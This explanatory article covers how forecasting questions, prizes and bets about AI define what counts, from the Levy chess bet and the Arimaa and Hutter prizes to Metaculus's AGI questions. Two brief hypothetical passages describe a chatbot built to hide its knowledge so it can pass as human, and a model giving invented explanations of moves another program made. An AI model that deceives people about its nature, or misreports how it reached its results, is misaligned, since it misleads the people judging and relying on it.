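# Which methods and systems count in AI forecasting questions, prizes and public bets

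## What a question, prize or bet about AI has to specify

A forecasting question about artificial intelligence (AI) asks people how likely some future achievement is, such as a program winning a mathematics contest before a given year. A prize offers money to whoever builds a program that does it. In a bet, two people who disagree about whether anyone will do it stake money on the outcome. All three depend on conditions written before the event. These have to name the task and specify what the AI may use: how much hardware and time, which tools, how many tries, and how much help from its makers. Forecasters call these conditions the resolution criteria, and the resolver is whoever applies them to what happened.

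### Who settles the matter

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of forecasters enter probabilities and are scored for accuracy. Only its administrators may resolve a question, and a yes-or-no question can end in four ways. It resolves "yes" if events met the criteria in time and "no" if they did not. Administrators choose "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because reports conflict. They annul a question when the facts are plain but the text doesn't make clear how to resolve it, or when events made one of its author's assumptions false. Neither ambiguous nor annulled questions are scored. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and its staff keep to the wording where they can, even when the question's background paragraphs conflict with it. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council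 of one or more people with authority to choose the outcome that fits best.

In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. A share that costs 75 cents and pays a dollar implies a 75% chance. On Manifold, which uses play money, the person who wrote the question also resolves it and may use personal judgement. Moderators overturn the result in exceptional cases, and they can cancel a market and return the stakes, which is Manifold's nearest equivalent to annulment. Manifold also allows partial resolutions, such as 60% yes. On Polymarket, a winning share pays a dollar and a losing one pays nothing. Anyone may propose an outcome, and if a proposal is disputed twice, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome. Kalshi, which also uses real money, decides outcomes itself. According to its *Market Outcomes*, it applies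 each contract's terms to information from a resolution source, the website, body or publication that the terms name as evidence.

The organiser or a jury decides the outcome of a prize. The 2026 rules of ARC Prize, a contest for programs that solve abstract puzzles, give the organiser sole discretion over awards and allow it to give more or fewer than planned. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest for school students, added a separate track for AI models in 2026. A jury verifies the entries in that track, and each competing organisation may nominate one representative to the jury (IOAI 2026).

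Two people who trust each other need none of this, and the blogger jefftk, in *Long Term Bets*, describes settling most wagers by email, with a joint investment account when there is more money or less trust. When trust is very low, bettors can use Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation service for wagers of two years or more, with the winnings going to charity. *The Rules of Long Bets* allow only a winner and a loser, with no partial wins. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive and agree.

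In the wager meant to open Long Bets, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. To pass, a computer must persuade human judges, in typed conversation, that it is a person. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out detailed rules. A committee of three, with one member for each bettor and one neutral member, appoints three judges. Each judge spends two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three human "foils". The computer must fool at least two judges, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of at least two foils.

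Bettors who don't define their terms may need someone to define them later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to define them later.

### The clairvoyance test

A standard check for ambiguity is whether someone who could see every future fact could settle the question without asking what its writer meant. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit this check to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Metaculus thinks a question on whether an AI will show a goal its creators did not supply would have trouble passing, because someone could watch everything the AI ever did and still not know which behaviour to count as a goal. It advises replacing such a question with several narrow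 ones that somebody can check.

Ordinary verbs cause the same difficulty. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. That could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which might come months apart. Having money at stake doesn't make people write more carefully. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement could satisfy a market contract that required "permanent" peace.

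Even a question that looks much firmer can leave the answer unclear. An example is whether an AI will earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for school students, before a certain date. Suppose the clairvoyant sees a program produce enough correct answers, but also sees that it ran for three days on thousands of chips, that an engineer first translated the problems into code, and that a second program threw away most of the drafts. The clairvoyant still couldn't tell whether this counts, because the required score is precise but it is unclear what the question's author meant by "an AI" earning it.

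A question can resolve cleanly and still miss the point. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to writing technical forecasting questions, gives the example of a question about the US government nationalising "an AI lab". It might resolve yes if the government nationalised Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing, because Ford has a self-driving research division. Another example is a question about when there will be a superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds that uses no "hardcoded knowledge". That phrase is vague, and the guide adds that few people seemed interested in the yearly Angry Birds contest, so the answer depended mainly on whether anyone with money and competence would bother to build one.

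This second complaint applies to restrictions on method generally. Each added restriction leaves fewer people with a reason to attempt the task in exactly the required way, so the question may resolve "no" only because nobody tried.

There are also rules for changing the terms of a question or bet, since no one can foresee every case. Metaculus' administrators may clarify an open question, preferably soon after it is published or when the added detail would not change its meaning much. Polymarket may publish additional context but may not change a question's fundamental intent. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to amend their terms, but only if the terms prove inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to what Turing intended.

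### What a rule about methods can fix

The things worth fixing make a fairly short list.

- Which components count as one system. The system boundary is the line between the AI on trial and outside help. Kurzweil's "Computer" may contain any nonbiological technology, simulated neurons included, but no living person and no living neurons. Some authors add a single-system requirement: one integrated program, and not a collection of specialised ones, must do all the tasks.
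- Computing power, time and money. A compute limit caps what a system may spend on an attempt. For its 2025 grand prize, ARC Prize asked for a score of at least 85% at a cost of about $2.50 a task.
- Tools and internet. Tool access is permission to use things outside the model, such as a code interpreter, a proof checker or web search. ARC Prize cuts off the internet during its official evaluation, which rules out any model that entrants can reach only through a company's servers.
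- Human help. At IOAI, "Humans may only initiate the run"; they may watch the output and restart a failed service, but may not correct an answer.
- When the system is frozen, and what it learned from. A freeze rule might oblige a developer to deposit the finished program before the examiners release the problems. Training material is a separate matter: in 2025 Google gave its olympiad model a curated collection of solutions and some general tips on IMO problems, according to the company's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog.
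- The number of attempts, and who selects among them. IOAI allows 50 submissions per problem.
- Whether the system must be public. ARC Prize makes entrants publish their code under an open licence before they learn their official private scores. IOAI ranks unreleased models but gives them no awards.

Several of these involve the harness, which is the software around a model that prompts it, stores its notes, runs its tools and selects among its answers. People wrote much of it, so resolvers may disagree about whether it counts as part of the system or as human help.

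An organiser can also require entrants to disclose what they used rather than limit what they can use. IOAI lets entrants use the internet, several cooperating agents and private tools if they declare them. It also expects them to publish running time, dollar cost and the amount of text the model read and wrote, partly to help separate entries that tie on quality. ARC Prize applies the limits above to its prize contest but also runs a public leaderboard that lifts the restrictions on compute and internet access. Leaderboard results don't count towards the prize, so a model can appear on the leaderboard and be ineligible for the money.

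### What ten attempts do to a score

Of all these items the number of attempts is the easiest to overlook, and it can decide the result by itself. Suppose a contest has five problems, a pass requires all five, and a system solves each problem with probability 0.3 per try. With one try at each, its chance of passing is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024,

or about 0.24%. Now give it ten independent tries at each problem and a perfect checker, which recognises a correct answer whenever there is one. The system fails on a problem only if all ten tries fail, which happens with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. So it solves each problem with probability of about 0.97, and all five with probability

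(1 − 0.7¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.87.

Nothing about the model has changed. Under the first rule it almost certainly fails and under the second it very probably passes.

Making *n* attempts and submitting only the best is called best-of-*n* selection. The mathematician Emily Riehl, writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), compares it to several students who work separately, then meet, choose the best solution and hand in only that one. Much depends on how well they choose, and on what they choose between:

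| Attempts rule | Chance per problem | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each problem | 30% | 0.24% |
| Ten tries at each, one picked at random | 30% | 0.24% |
| Ten complete papers, the best paper submitted | does not apply | 2.4% |
| Ten tries at each, a checker that finds an existing correct answer 90% of the time | 87% | 51% |
| Ten tries at each, a perfect checker | 97% | 87% |

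A rule that allows "ten attempts" has to specify whether that means ten at each problem or ten at the whole paper. In the third row, the difference is between 87% and 2.4%.

Mathematics has a nearly perfect checker for formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean that a computer can check. As Riehl says, the checking software accepts a formal proof only if every step holds. An informal proof, written in ordinary prose, needs a human reader or another model to check it, and either can err. If a person selects the answer, the question of human help also comes up again, because choosing the right answer out of ten may take mathematical skill.

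A spending limit also limits the number of attempts. If each attempt costs 50 cents, a cap of $2.50 per problem pays for five, and the chance of passing with a perfect checker falls from 87% to about 40%.

These figures assume that the tries are independent. If the system always solves the same three problems in ten and never the other seven, extra tries don't help. Real systems fall between these two cases, so an author can't work out the effect of an attempts rule from the average success rate alone.

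### Why restrict methods at all

Some people restrict methods because their claim is about how the machine gets its results. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes artificial general cleverness as a more honest label* reports that Tao, a mathematician, distinguishes intelligence from "general cleverness". A clever system may solve hard problems through improvised methods, raw computing power or its training data, especially when strict tests filter out its mistakes. Anyone trying to tell the two apart will care about limits on compute, training material and attempts, because without them either intelligence or cleverness could produce a pass.

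Rules about methods can make a comparison fairer. Riehl objected to comparing the AI results from the 2025 IMO with the students' because the students could not pool ten drafts, and would probably have scored higher if they could. Rules can also require that results be checkable. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate the methods behind those AI results, including the amount of compute and any human involvement, or say whether the results could be reproduced. IOAI addresses this concern by giving awards only to models whose results its jury can reproduce independently.

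Another group cares only about the outcome. If a proof is correct, someone who needs the theorem has little reason to ask how many failed drafts came first. The Turing test comes from this way of thinking. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard should the Turing test be* points out that Turing meant the test to ignore the mechanisms of thought. This is probably the right attitude for someone who will simply use the result, and it makes the rules much shorter. But even Kurzweil and Kapor, who let the computer use any nonbiological technology, had to set limits. Under their terms, the computer may not include a person, and no judge or foil may use machine intelligence, whether from an implant or from a computer on the desk.

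## Hardware limits and human help in prizes and bets before 2020

The chess master David Levy made a bet with far fewer rules in 1968. The AI researcher John McCarthy had told him that a computer would beat him within ten years, and Levy bet that none would. Levy and Newborn recount in *The Levy Bet* (1982) that Levy offered to stake £500, then worth $1,250, and that Donald Michie, the host that evening, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

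### A chess bet with no limit on the machine

Levy claimed that no chess program would beat him in a tournament match in that time, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978*. Accounts of the bet mention no limit on the computer's speed, size or price, so the programmers could use any machine they could get. In December 1977 Levy beat Kaissa, the strongest Russian program, which ran on an Amdahl computer, and in August 1978 he beat Chess 4.7 by 3.5 to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. He won the bet with the second match, which was played in Toronto. Chess 4.7 ran on a CDC Cyber 176 mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

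Levy's bet was meant to test only playing strength, and it did. Because Chess 4.7 lost, nobody had to decide whether running it on a mainframe was fair. If it had won, Levy might have complained that he never meant to play a mainframe.

The human side of the comparison was less stable. After the bet expired, Levy beat Cray Blitz and then lost to Deep Thought in 1989. By then, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, he had not competed seriously for more than ten years, while Deep Thought had recently played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Peter Jansen, who operated Deep Thought, later told Levy that the program had gained 30 new evaluation terms (rules for scoring features of a position) before the match with Levy. The result of a bet against one named person depends on that person's form as well as the program's, and without a rule that freezes the program, its programmers can keep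 changing it until the first move.

### Arimaa and the $1,000 computer

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov using specially designed chips. The computer engineer Omar Syed responded by inventing Arimaa, a game played with an ordinary chess set that he hoped people would find easy and computers hard. A turn consists of up to four small steps, which gives a player about 17,000 legal moves on average, compared with about 30 in chess. According to Arimaa's website, at 20,000 moves per turn, a program that looked ahead two turns for each player would face 20,000⁴ positions, or 160 million billion. A computer checking a billion positions a second would need about five years. Real programs skip most of those positions, but enough remain to make a deep search very difficult.

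Syed cited Levy's bet as a model and offered $10,000 for a program that beat top human players before 2020. Unlike Levy's bet, the prize had a hardware limit. The 2004 rules, in Arimaa's *Omar Syed vs bot_Bomb*, specify a standard general-purpose computer costing no more than $1,000 before tax and shipping. The organisers chose the machine and its operating system each year. They said they wanted progress in software to win the prize, since advances in hardware were "almost guaranteed".

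The rules also limited human help on both sides. After submitting a program for the playoffs, programmers could not alter it by hand until the challenge match ended, though the program could automatically analyze past games and modify itself. The human player could plan a turn by moving pieces on a spare board or a screen, but could not use anything that suggested a move.

A price cap limits compute only loosely, because $1,000 bought a much faster computer in 2015 than in 2004. The later terms on Arimaa's website set no price cap but require a general-purpose, off-the-shelf machine with no specialised hardware. The program must also beat three people, over at least three games each.

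Humans won every year until April 18, 2015, when a program called Sharp won 7–2, the same score by which humans had won the year before. Its author, David Wu, had been entering since 2008 and received $12,000, according to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*. The best evidence on what changed is in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, where Wu reports testing each version of Sharp against older ones. The 2015 version had gained about 400 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) in a year, which implies that it would win roughly ten games for every one it lost to its predecessor. Both versions had the same time to think in these tests, so the gain came from better software rather than faster hardware, which was the distinction Syed had cared about. Wu adds that the win probably also took some luck.

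The organisers also hoped for "new and different approaches" that would move the field away from Deep Blue's way of looking ahead, though they never wrote this into the rules. Sharp also looked ahead, using alpha-beta search, the standard chess method, in which a program abandons a line of play once it has proved that a better alternative exists. Wu's advance was in choosing which moves to search deeply. He trained a model on thousands of expert games, and it ranked the expert's actual move in the top 1% of legal moves more than 80% of the time. The model was too slow to use beyond the first move of each search, so he wrote generators by hand for later moves. The code that judges positions was also hand-written and ran to thousands of lines.

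The hardware cap excluded Deep Blue's chips but allowed most of its method, along with a great deal of human knowledge of Arimaa. The rules permitted that knowledge because Wu added it before the deadline. Syed's website had carried an estimate that look-ahead alone would not beat the best players until at least 2020. Whether Sharp refutes that estimate depends on how much learned and hand-coded guidance a program can have and still count as look-ahead "alone".

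### The Hutter Prize and the size of the decompressor

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter has run a prize for text compression since 2006. He argues that compressing text well requires predicting it, and that predicting it well requires something like understanding. Since 2020 the task has been to shrink a file called enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of Wikipedia, without losing any characters. The fund is nominally €500,000, and a program earns the same percentage of it as the percentage by which it beats the record, with a minimum of 1%.

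The Hutter Prize's limits are much tighter than Arimaa's. A program may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of temporary disk space, and it may not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip usually used to train neural networks. It may take no input from the internet, a dictionary or any other outside source. It must run in under 70,000/*T* hours, where *T* is the machine's score on a standard speed test. One of the official test machines scores about 1,427 on a single core, which allows 49 hours. With four cores it scores about 4,667, which allows only 15 hours, so using more cores doesn't let a program do more computation.

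The Hutter Prize score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the programs. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the prize's FAQ, justifies counting the programs with an extreme case. Someone could write a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains all of enwik9 and prints it out. The compressed file would then be empty, and the entry would get a perfect score of zero if the program's size didn't count.

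The size rule and the time limit together keep out neural compressors that get better ratios. It takes a few steps to see why.

1. The compressor predicts each next piece of text and stores only what the prediction left uncertain. A piece to which it gave probability *p* costs about log₂(1/*p*) bits. At a probability of one half that is 1 bit, and at one in a thousand it is about 10.
2. The decompressor has to make exactly the same predictions to reverse the process, so it needs the same model. If the model is a trained neural network, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) count towards the total. A network with 163 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 326 MB. The prize record is about 111 MB for everything.
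3. A programmer can avoid storing the weights by starting with an untrained network and training it during compression. The network predicts some text, the program encodes it, and the network then learns from it. The decompressor recovers the same text in the same order and repeats the same training, so its weights match at every step. Only the short code for the network counts.
4. The cost has now moved from size to time. Both programs must train a large network on a billion bytes, which is slow without a GPU, and the prize forbids GPUs.

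The results appear in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a separate ranking without these caps. Two of its leading programs in May 2026 were nncp, which uses a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), and cmix, which blends the predictions of many models. A newer transformer entry, Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026), compressed the file to 105,388,353 bytes. He included a small pretrained network, compressed to 4.33 MB, as a starting point and copied its two layers into twelve, which then continued learning. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, reports that two Nvidia B200 GPUs take about a week to compress the file and another week to restore it. Downing also reports that a dozen hybrid compressors have better scores, though none relies on a neural network alone.

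| Program | Size with decompressor (bytes) | Time to compress | Obstacle under the prize rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| tufazip | 105,388,353 | about a week | GPUs and time |
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 67 hours | too slow without a GPU |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 173 hours | time, and 31 GB of memory |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | 76 hours | none: it won the prize |

The hours were measured on different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. Fx2-cmix, for example, took 76 hours in Mahoney's listing but finished just within the limit of about 50 hours on the prize's own hardware. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll submitted it in September 2024, and it still held the record in April 2026. The table in Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists it at 110,793,128 bytes, about 440,000 more than Mahoney's figure, because the prize counts the compressor as well as the decompressor.

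This small difference in counting matters a lot for tufazip, because its pretrained weights would have to be in both programs unless the compressor could recompute them from the file. A second copy would raise its total to about 109.7 MB, and a new winner must get below 109,685,197 bytes. So even without the hardware limits, an entry that looks 5% better than the record would be roughly at the prize threshold.

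Critics object that the limits exclude large neural networks, whose advantage appears only with far more data and computation than the prize allows. Hutter defends the limits partly on grounds of fairness. One of his most successful contestants had to cycle seven or eight kilometres to reach a computer with even 512 MB of memory. If 10,000 people were interested and half paid €100 each for more memory, they would spend €500,000, as much as the whole fund. He also argues that more computing power improves almost any compressor, so without a cap the prize would go to whoever could spend the most. He thinks GPUs favour methods that split neatly into identical parallel operations and discourage other ideas.

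He considered penalizing slowness instead of setting a fixed limit. In theory, the penalty should be one bit for each doubling of the running time. But a program that runs for 30 days would then be penalized only 21 bits (less than three bytes) more than one that runs for a second, so the penalty would make no practical difference.

These arguments support some of the limits better than others. Counting the decompressor hardly seems arbitrary, because the contest is meaningless without it. The caps on memory and processors are a choice about who should be able to compete, as Hutter more or less acknowledges when he says that "some limit needs to be set". He raised the memory and time limits tenfold in 2020 as ordinary computers improved. The caps do exclude good programs. In August 2006 the organisers rejected Dmitry Shkarin's entry for using 1,650 MB of memory, although it beat the baseline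 by 1.5% in half an hour, when rivals took five hours or more.

The Hutter Prize works as a test of how much people can get out of a modest computer, but it has been a poor guide to progress in AI, which Hutter wanted it to encourage. Between July 2019 and September 2024, successive refinements of one family of compressors lowered the record by about 5%, while language models went from writing shaky paragraphs to passing professional exams.

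### Who counts as human in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) puts no limit on the computer's hardware. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor is right or to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong. The two men spent months negotiating the line between machines and people. Kurzweil's rules define a human as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, with no machine enhancement of their intelligence and no genetic engineering beyond the human level of that year.

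The ban on machine help for judges and foils keeps the test from getting harder for the computer. A judge with detection software might catch a computer that would fool any unaided person, and a foil with an implant might make ordinary human conversation look suspicious. The clause probably read like science fiction in 2002, but today it would rule out something as simple as a foil using a chatbot during the test.

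The interviews take place by text messages of the kind people exchanged in 2001. Kapor argued in KurzweilAI's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a computer would have to communicate through this medium at least as competently as a person. A few minutes of small talk wouldn't show that, so the interviews total 24 hours to test whether the computer can keep up the imitation.

The requirement proved useful in 2014, when news outlets reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed nothing because the conversations had lasted five minutes and the chatbot needed to fool only 30% of the judges. The bet requires a machine to fool at least two of three judges in two-hour interviews, which is much harder.

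The bet is still open. According to a clarification to the forecasting question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation can settle it, so Kurzweil does not win if a model passes someone else's test. In October 2025, forecasters gave him an 85% chance on a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

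## The single-system requirement in Metaculus's questions on general AI, 2020 to 2026

Kurzweil and Kapor put no limit on how many separate programs their computer may contain. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters in January 2020 to predict when somebody would announce one program that could do four very different tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. "Weakly general" AI was a modest version of AGI that someone could check.

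### Four tests for one program

The wording appears in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a 2023 reprint under that outlet's name. The candidate has to be "a single unified software system", and a typical college-educated person should find all of its tests easy. It must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots that tried to pass as people;
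- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set, where the system works out what a pronoun refers to (in "the cup didn't fit in the box because it was too small", the box was too small);
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college-admissions test, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
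- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The SAT threshold was 600 points in 2016, which is not high. The game is hard for a program that learns by trial and error, because the long gaps between rewards give it little to learn from. The 100-hour limit on playing time is also tight. At an Atari console's 60 frames a second, it allows 21.6 million frames, while researchers commonly train Atari programs on 200 million, or about 926 hours.

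The question can resolve when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of Anthony's choosing decide by majority vote.

### What "unified" rules out

The definition of "unified" covers both behaviour and construction. The system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays a game. It should also be one system that applies to many problems, and must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one of the tests.

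In 2020 a bundle of programs would have failed both parts of the requirement. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* names the two programs that made the question look nearly settled that year: GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and Agent57, a DeepMind program that played Atari games. GPT-3 could not process images and Agent57 could not produce language, so even if someone had connected them, GPT-3 would have had no information about what Agent57 was doing. Language models can now read images and operate other software, so a system can pass the behavioural part and fail the other.

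A language model that calls a separate game-playing program can watch the screen, point out the ladder and the skull, and report that the explorer has reached the twelfth room, all without choosing a move. It does everything in the examples, but it should not count, because it is exactly the bundle the definition was supposed to exclude.

A single multimodal model, meaning one network that handles both text and images, easily meets the requirement because it uses the same weights for all four tasks and has no separate sub-systems. But a developer could train such a model further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and this one game. It would still be one network, though it might be no better than before at a fifth task. If the developer instead made a separate copy for each test, the copies would be a bundle again, even if they all had the same product name. The question doesn't require the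 same version to take every test.

Some products route requests among several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, software sent easy requests to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasoned at length. Both models were general-purpose, so the product probably meets the single-system requirement. It would not if the router sent game screens to a network that could only play Atari, because the definition excludes such specialists.

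The hardest case is an agent that trains another system to play the game. Suppose a language model writes a training program, and a small network practises for 90 hours and then plays *Montezuma's Revenge*. The small network is specialised, but the agent created it without an engineer's help and could presumably do the same for other games. That makes the agent much closer to a general system than to a set of specialised ones cobbled together. A panel that considered the purpose of the rule would probably accept it, but Metaculus's staff usually keep to the wording, which suggests rejecting it. The hours would also need careful counting, since a hundred copies that play for an hour each use up the whole 100-hour allowance. Failed training runs ought to count too, though the criteria don't cover them.

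Critics say the question's examples are too easy to satisfy. The definition expressly does not require introspection, so a system's explanation need not describe how it actually reached its answer. A model could invent a plausible story about moves that another program made. Defenders reply that the ban on specialised sub-systems rules out such combinations of programs, and that one system able to do four such different things could do many others.

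The defenders are right about bundles, but their reply doesn't cover a single network trained for exactly these tests, because the definition restricts specialised parts and barely restricts specialised training. One defender conceded that somebody could probably build such a network already, but added that nobody seemed to be doing it, which is not very surprising because there is no prize for it.

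The same dispute affected prices on Manifold. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when Metaculus's median forecast was October 18, 2025. One trader bet against it because of the game and the "unified system" requirement. Another thought that a model had met everything except the Turing test and unification, and called unification "somewhat subjective". The market's creator then replaced Metaculus's strict criteria with their own judgement and that of a majority of industry experts. The creator expected weak AGI to arrive in time but bet on "no" because the experts might not recognise it. Traders in olympiad markets later argued about whether an ensemble of programs counts as one AI.

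### A contest that ended and exams that everyone has seen

The last Loebner Prize contest, in 2019, had no traditional judges. A May 2023 post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, reconstructs the earlier format. Four judges each questioned four pairs, each made up of a chatbot and a person, for 25 minutes per pair. A chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it.

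A chatbot may also give itself away by knowing too much. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway probably wouldn't know it. Refusals can also reveal a chatbot, since most commercial ones lecture anyone who asks how to make a chemical weapon. A company that wanted its chatbot to pass as human would have to build a version that hides what it knows and doesn't lecture.

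The word "reliably" makes things worse. Suppose a program imitates people perfectly, so that each judge can only guess between it and the human. The program fools each judge with probability one half, and it fools at least two of the four with probability

1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16 ≈ 0.69.

So a flawless imitator would miss the silver medal in nearly a third of contests and win three in a row only about a third of the time. The criteria don't set a pass rate, and a sensible one couldn't be very high under this format.

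Metaculus's administrators have clarified that they read the clause as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests had asked Winograd-style questions. The most-cited evidence of a pass is an experiment in which judges chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as the human 73% of the time, but those judges had only five minutes and were not experts.

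The clause refers to a *type* of test, so someone could still hold one without the prize. Questions that depended on the contest itself were harder to resolve. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which had five forecasters, resolved as ambiguous in March 2025. Under the site's definitions, annulment seems to fit better, because it was clear that the prize had stopped. The weak question also links to Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which in December 2024 was closed to new forecasts but not yet resolved.

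The limit on SAT training data is even more outdated. It was meant to stop a system from memorising the exam, and it let developers train on other mathematics problems that were arguably distinct. That made sense when researchers assembled a training set for a particular task. Today's language models learn from a large part of the public internet, which almost certainly includes more than ten SAT papers. Outsiders can't check, because developers rarely publish their training data. As one trader in the Manifold market put it, nobody will leave those exams out just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria. A newly written exam would guard against memorisation better, but the clause requires one from about 2015 to 2020, and all the papers from those years predate today's models.

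Copies of the question differ. One quoted version leaves out the training limit and ends the clause at the images of the exam pages. In another, the four tests define "an artificial general intelligence", where the 2023 text in Our World in Data has only "AI system". "AI system" is the better wording, since few people would now call those four tests a definition of AGI.

### The stronger question and Barnett's Turing test

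Metaculus has a second question that drops the word "weakly", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria for a play-money market. Each task need only be one that "at least some humans" can do. The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. It must assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robot hands and written instructions. It must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

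The "unified" clause is nearly the same, with model assembly in place of the video game, but it is harder to apply to a robot. Many robots use a language model to plan and a separate controller to move the arms, and the planner can report on its progress without controlling any of the joints. A strict reader would call the controller a specialised sub-system, while a lenient one would class it with the "appropriate actuators" that the criteria let the builder supply.

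This question also has three ways to resolve, the third of which is a vote by the author and two experts. In the weak question, the panel meets only if there is a dispute about a system. Here its vote can resolve the question, which may be useful if nobody builds the model car.

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the Metaculus question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, thought the existing definitions were out of date and wrote Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) to replace them. "Long" means at least two hours. "Informed" means the judges and the human participants all have expert knowledge of AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means they are all trying to make the AI lose. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

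Barnett's question has no single-system requirement, and it probably doesn't need one. A judge with two hours can ask about anything, so a bundle of specialist systems would have to cover everything a person might be asked. The difficulty comes from the expert judges rather than the pass mark, which is easier for a good imitator to meet than the Loebner silver medal's. The AI has to outrank only one of the five human participants in a judge's opinion, so a perfect imitator fails with that judge only if it happens to be ranked last of six. With four judges, it would pass about 98% of the time, against 69% for the Loebner silver medal.

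The weakness is that somebody has to organise the test. Traders in Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a high-quality Turing test, found no such test planned before the one Long Bets is due to hold in 2029. One trader thought the best chance of an early resolution was for Kapor or Kurzweil to concede without a test.

Other play-money markets show little agreement on these definitions. A trader suggested Barnett's wording for Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, and another replied that the Metaculus and Long Bets versions were "useless". In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that whichever system resolves the stronger question will not seem like AGI to the market's author, though very little play money was at stake.

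### Forecast dates, and why the weak question is still open

The stronger question's median forecast moved first. The Decoder reported in the early 2020s that it had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year. It has moved much less since then, and the weak question's median has shifted both earlier and later.

| When forecast | Weak question, median | Stronger question, median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
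| Mid-2025 | May 2, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Summer 2025 | April 19, 2027 | | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| December 24, 2025 | | May 2033 | Manifold |
| Spring 2026 | June 23, 2028 | | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 | Metaculus |

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the weak median moved 14 months later. AI models improved a great deal in that time, so the change more likely reflects the chance that nobody would run the tests, or that the author's panel would be strict, than a belief that the tasks were harder than forecasters had thought. Some forecasters may also be predicting when their own idea of AGI will arrive rather than when the criteria will be met, which would make the medians harder to interpret in either direction.

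Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026, and neither is known to have resolved by December. In October 2025, the estimate for Barnett's question was May 10, 2029.

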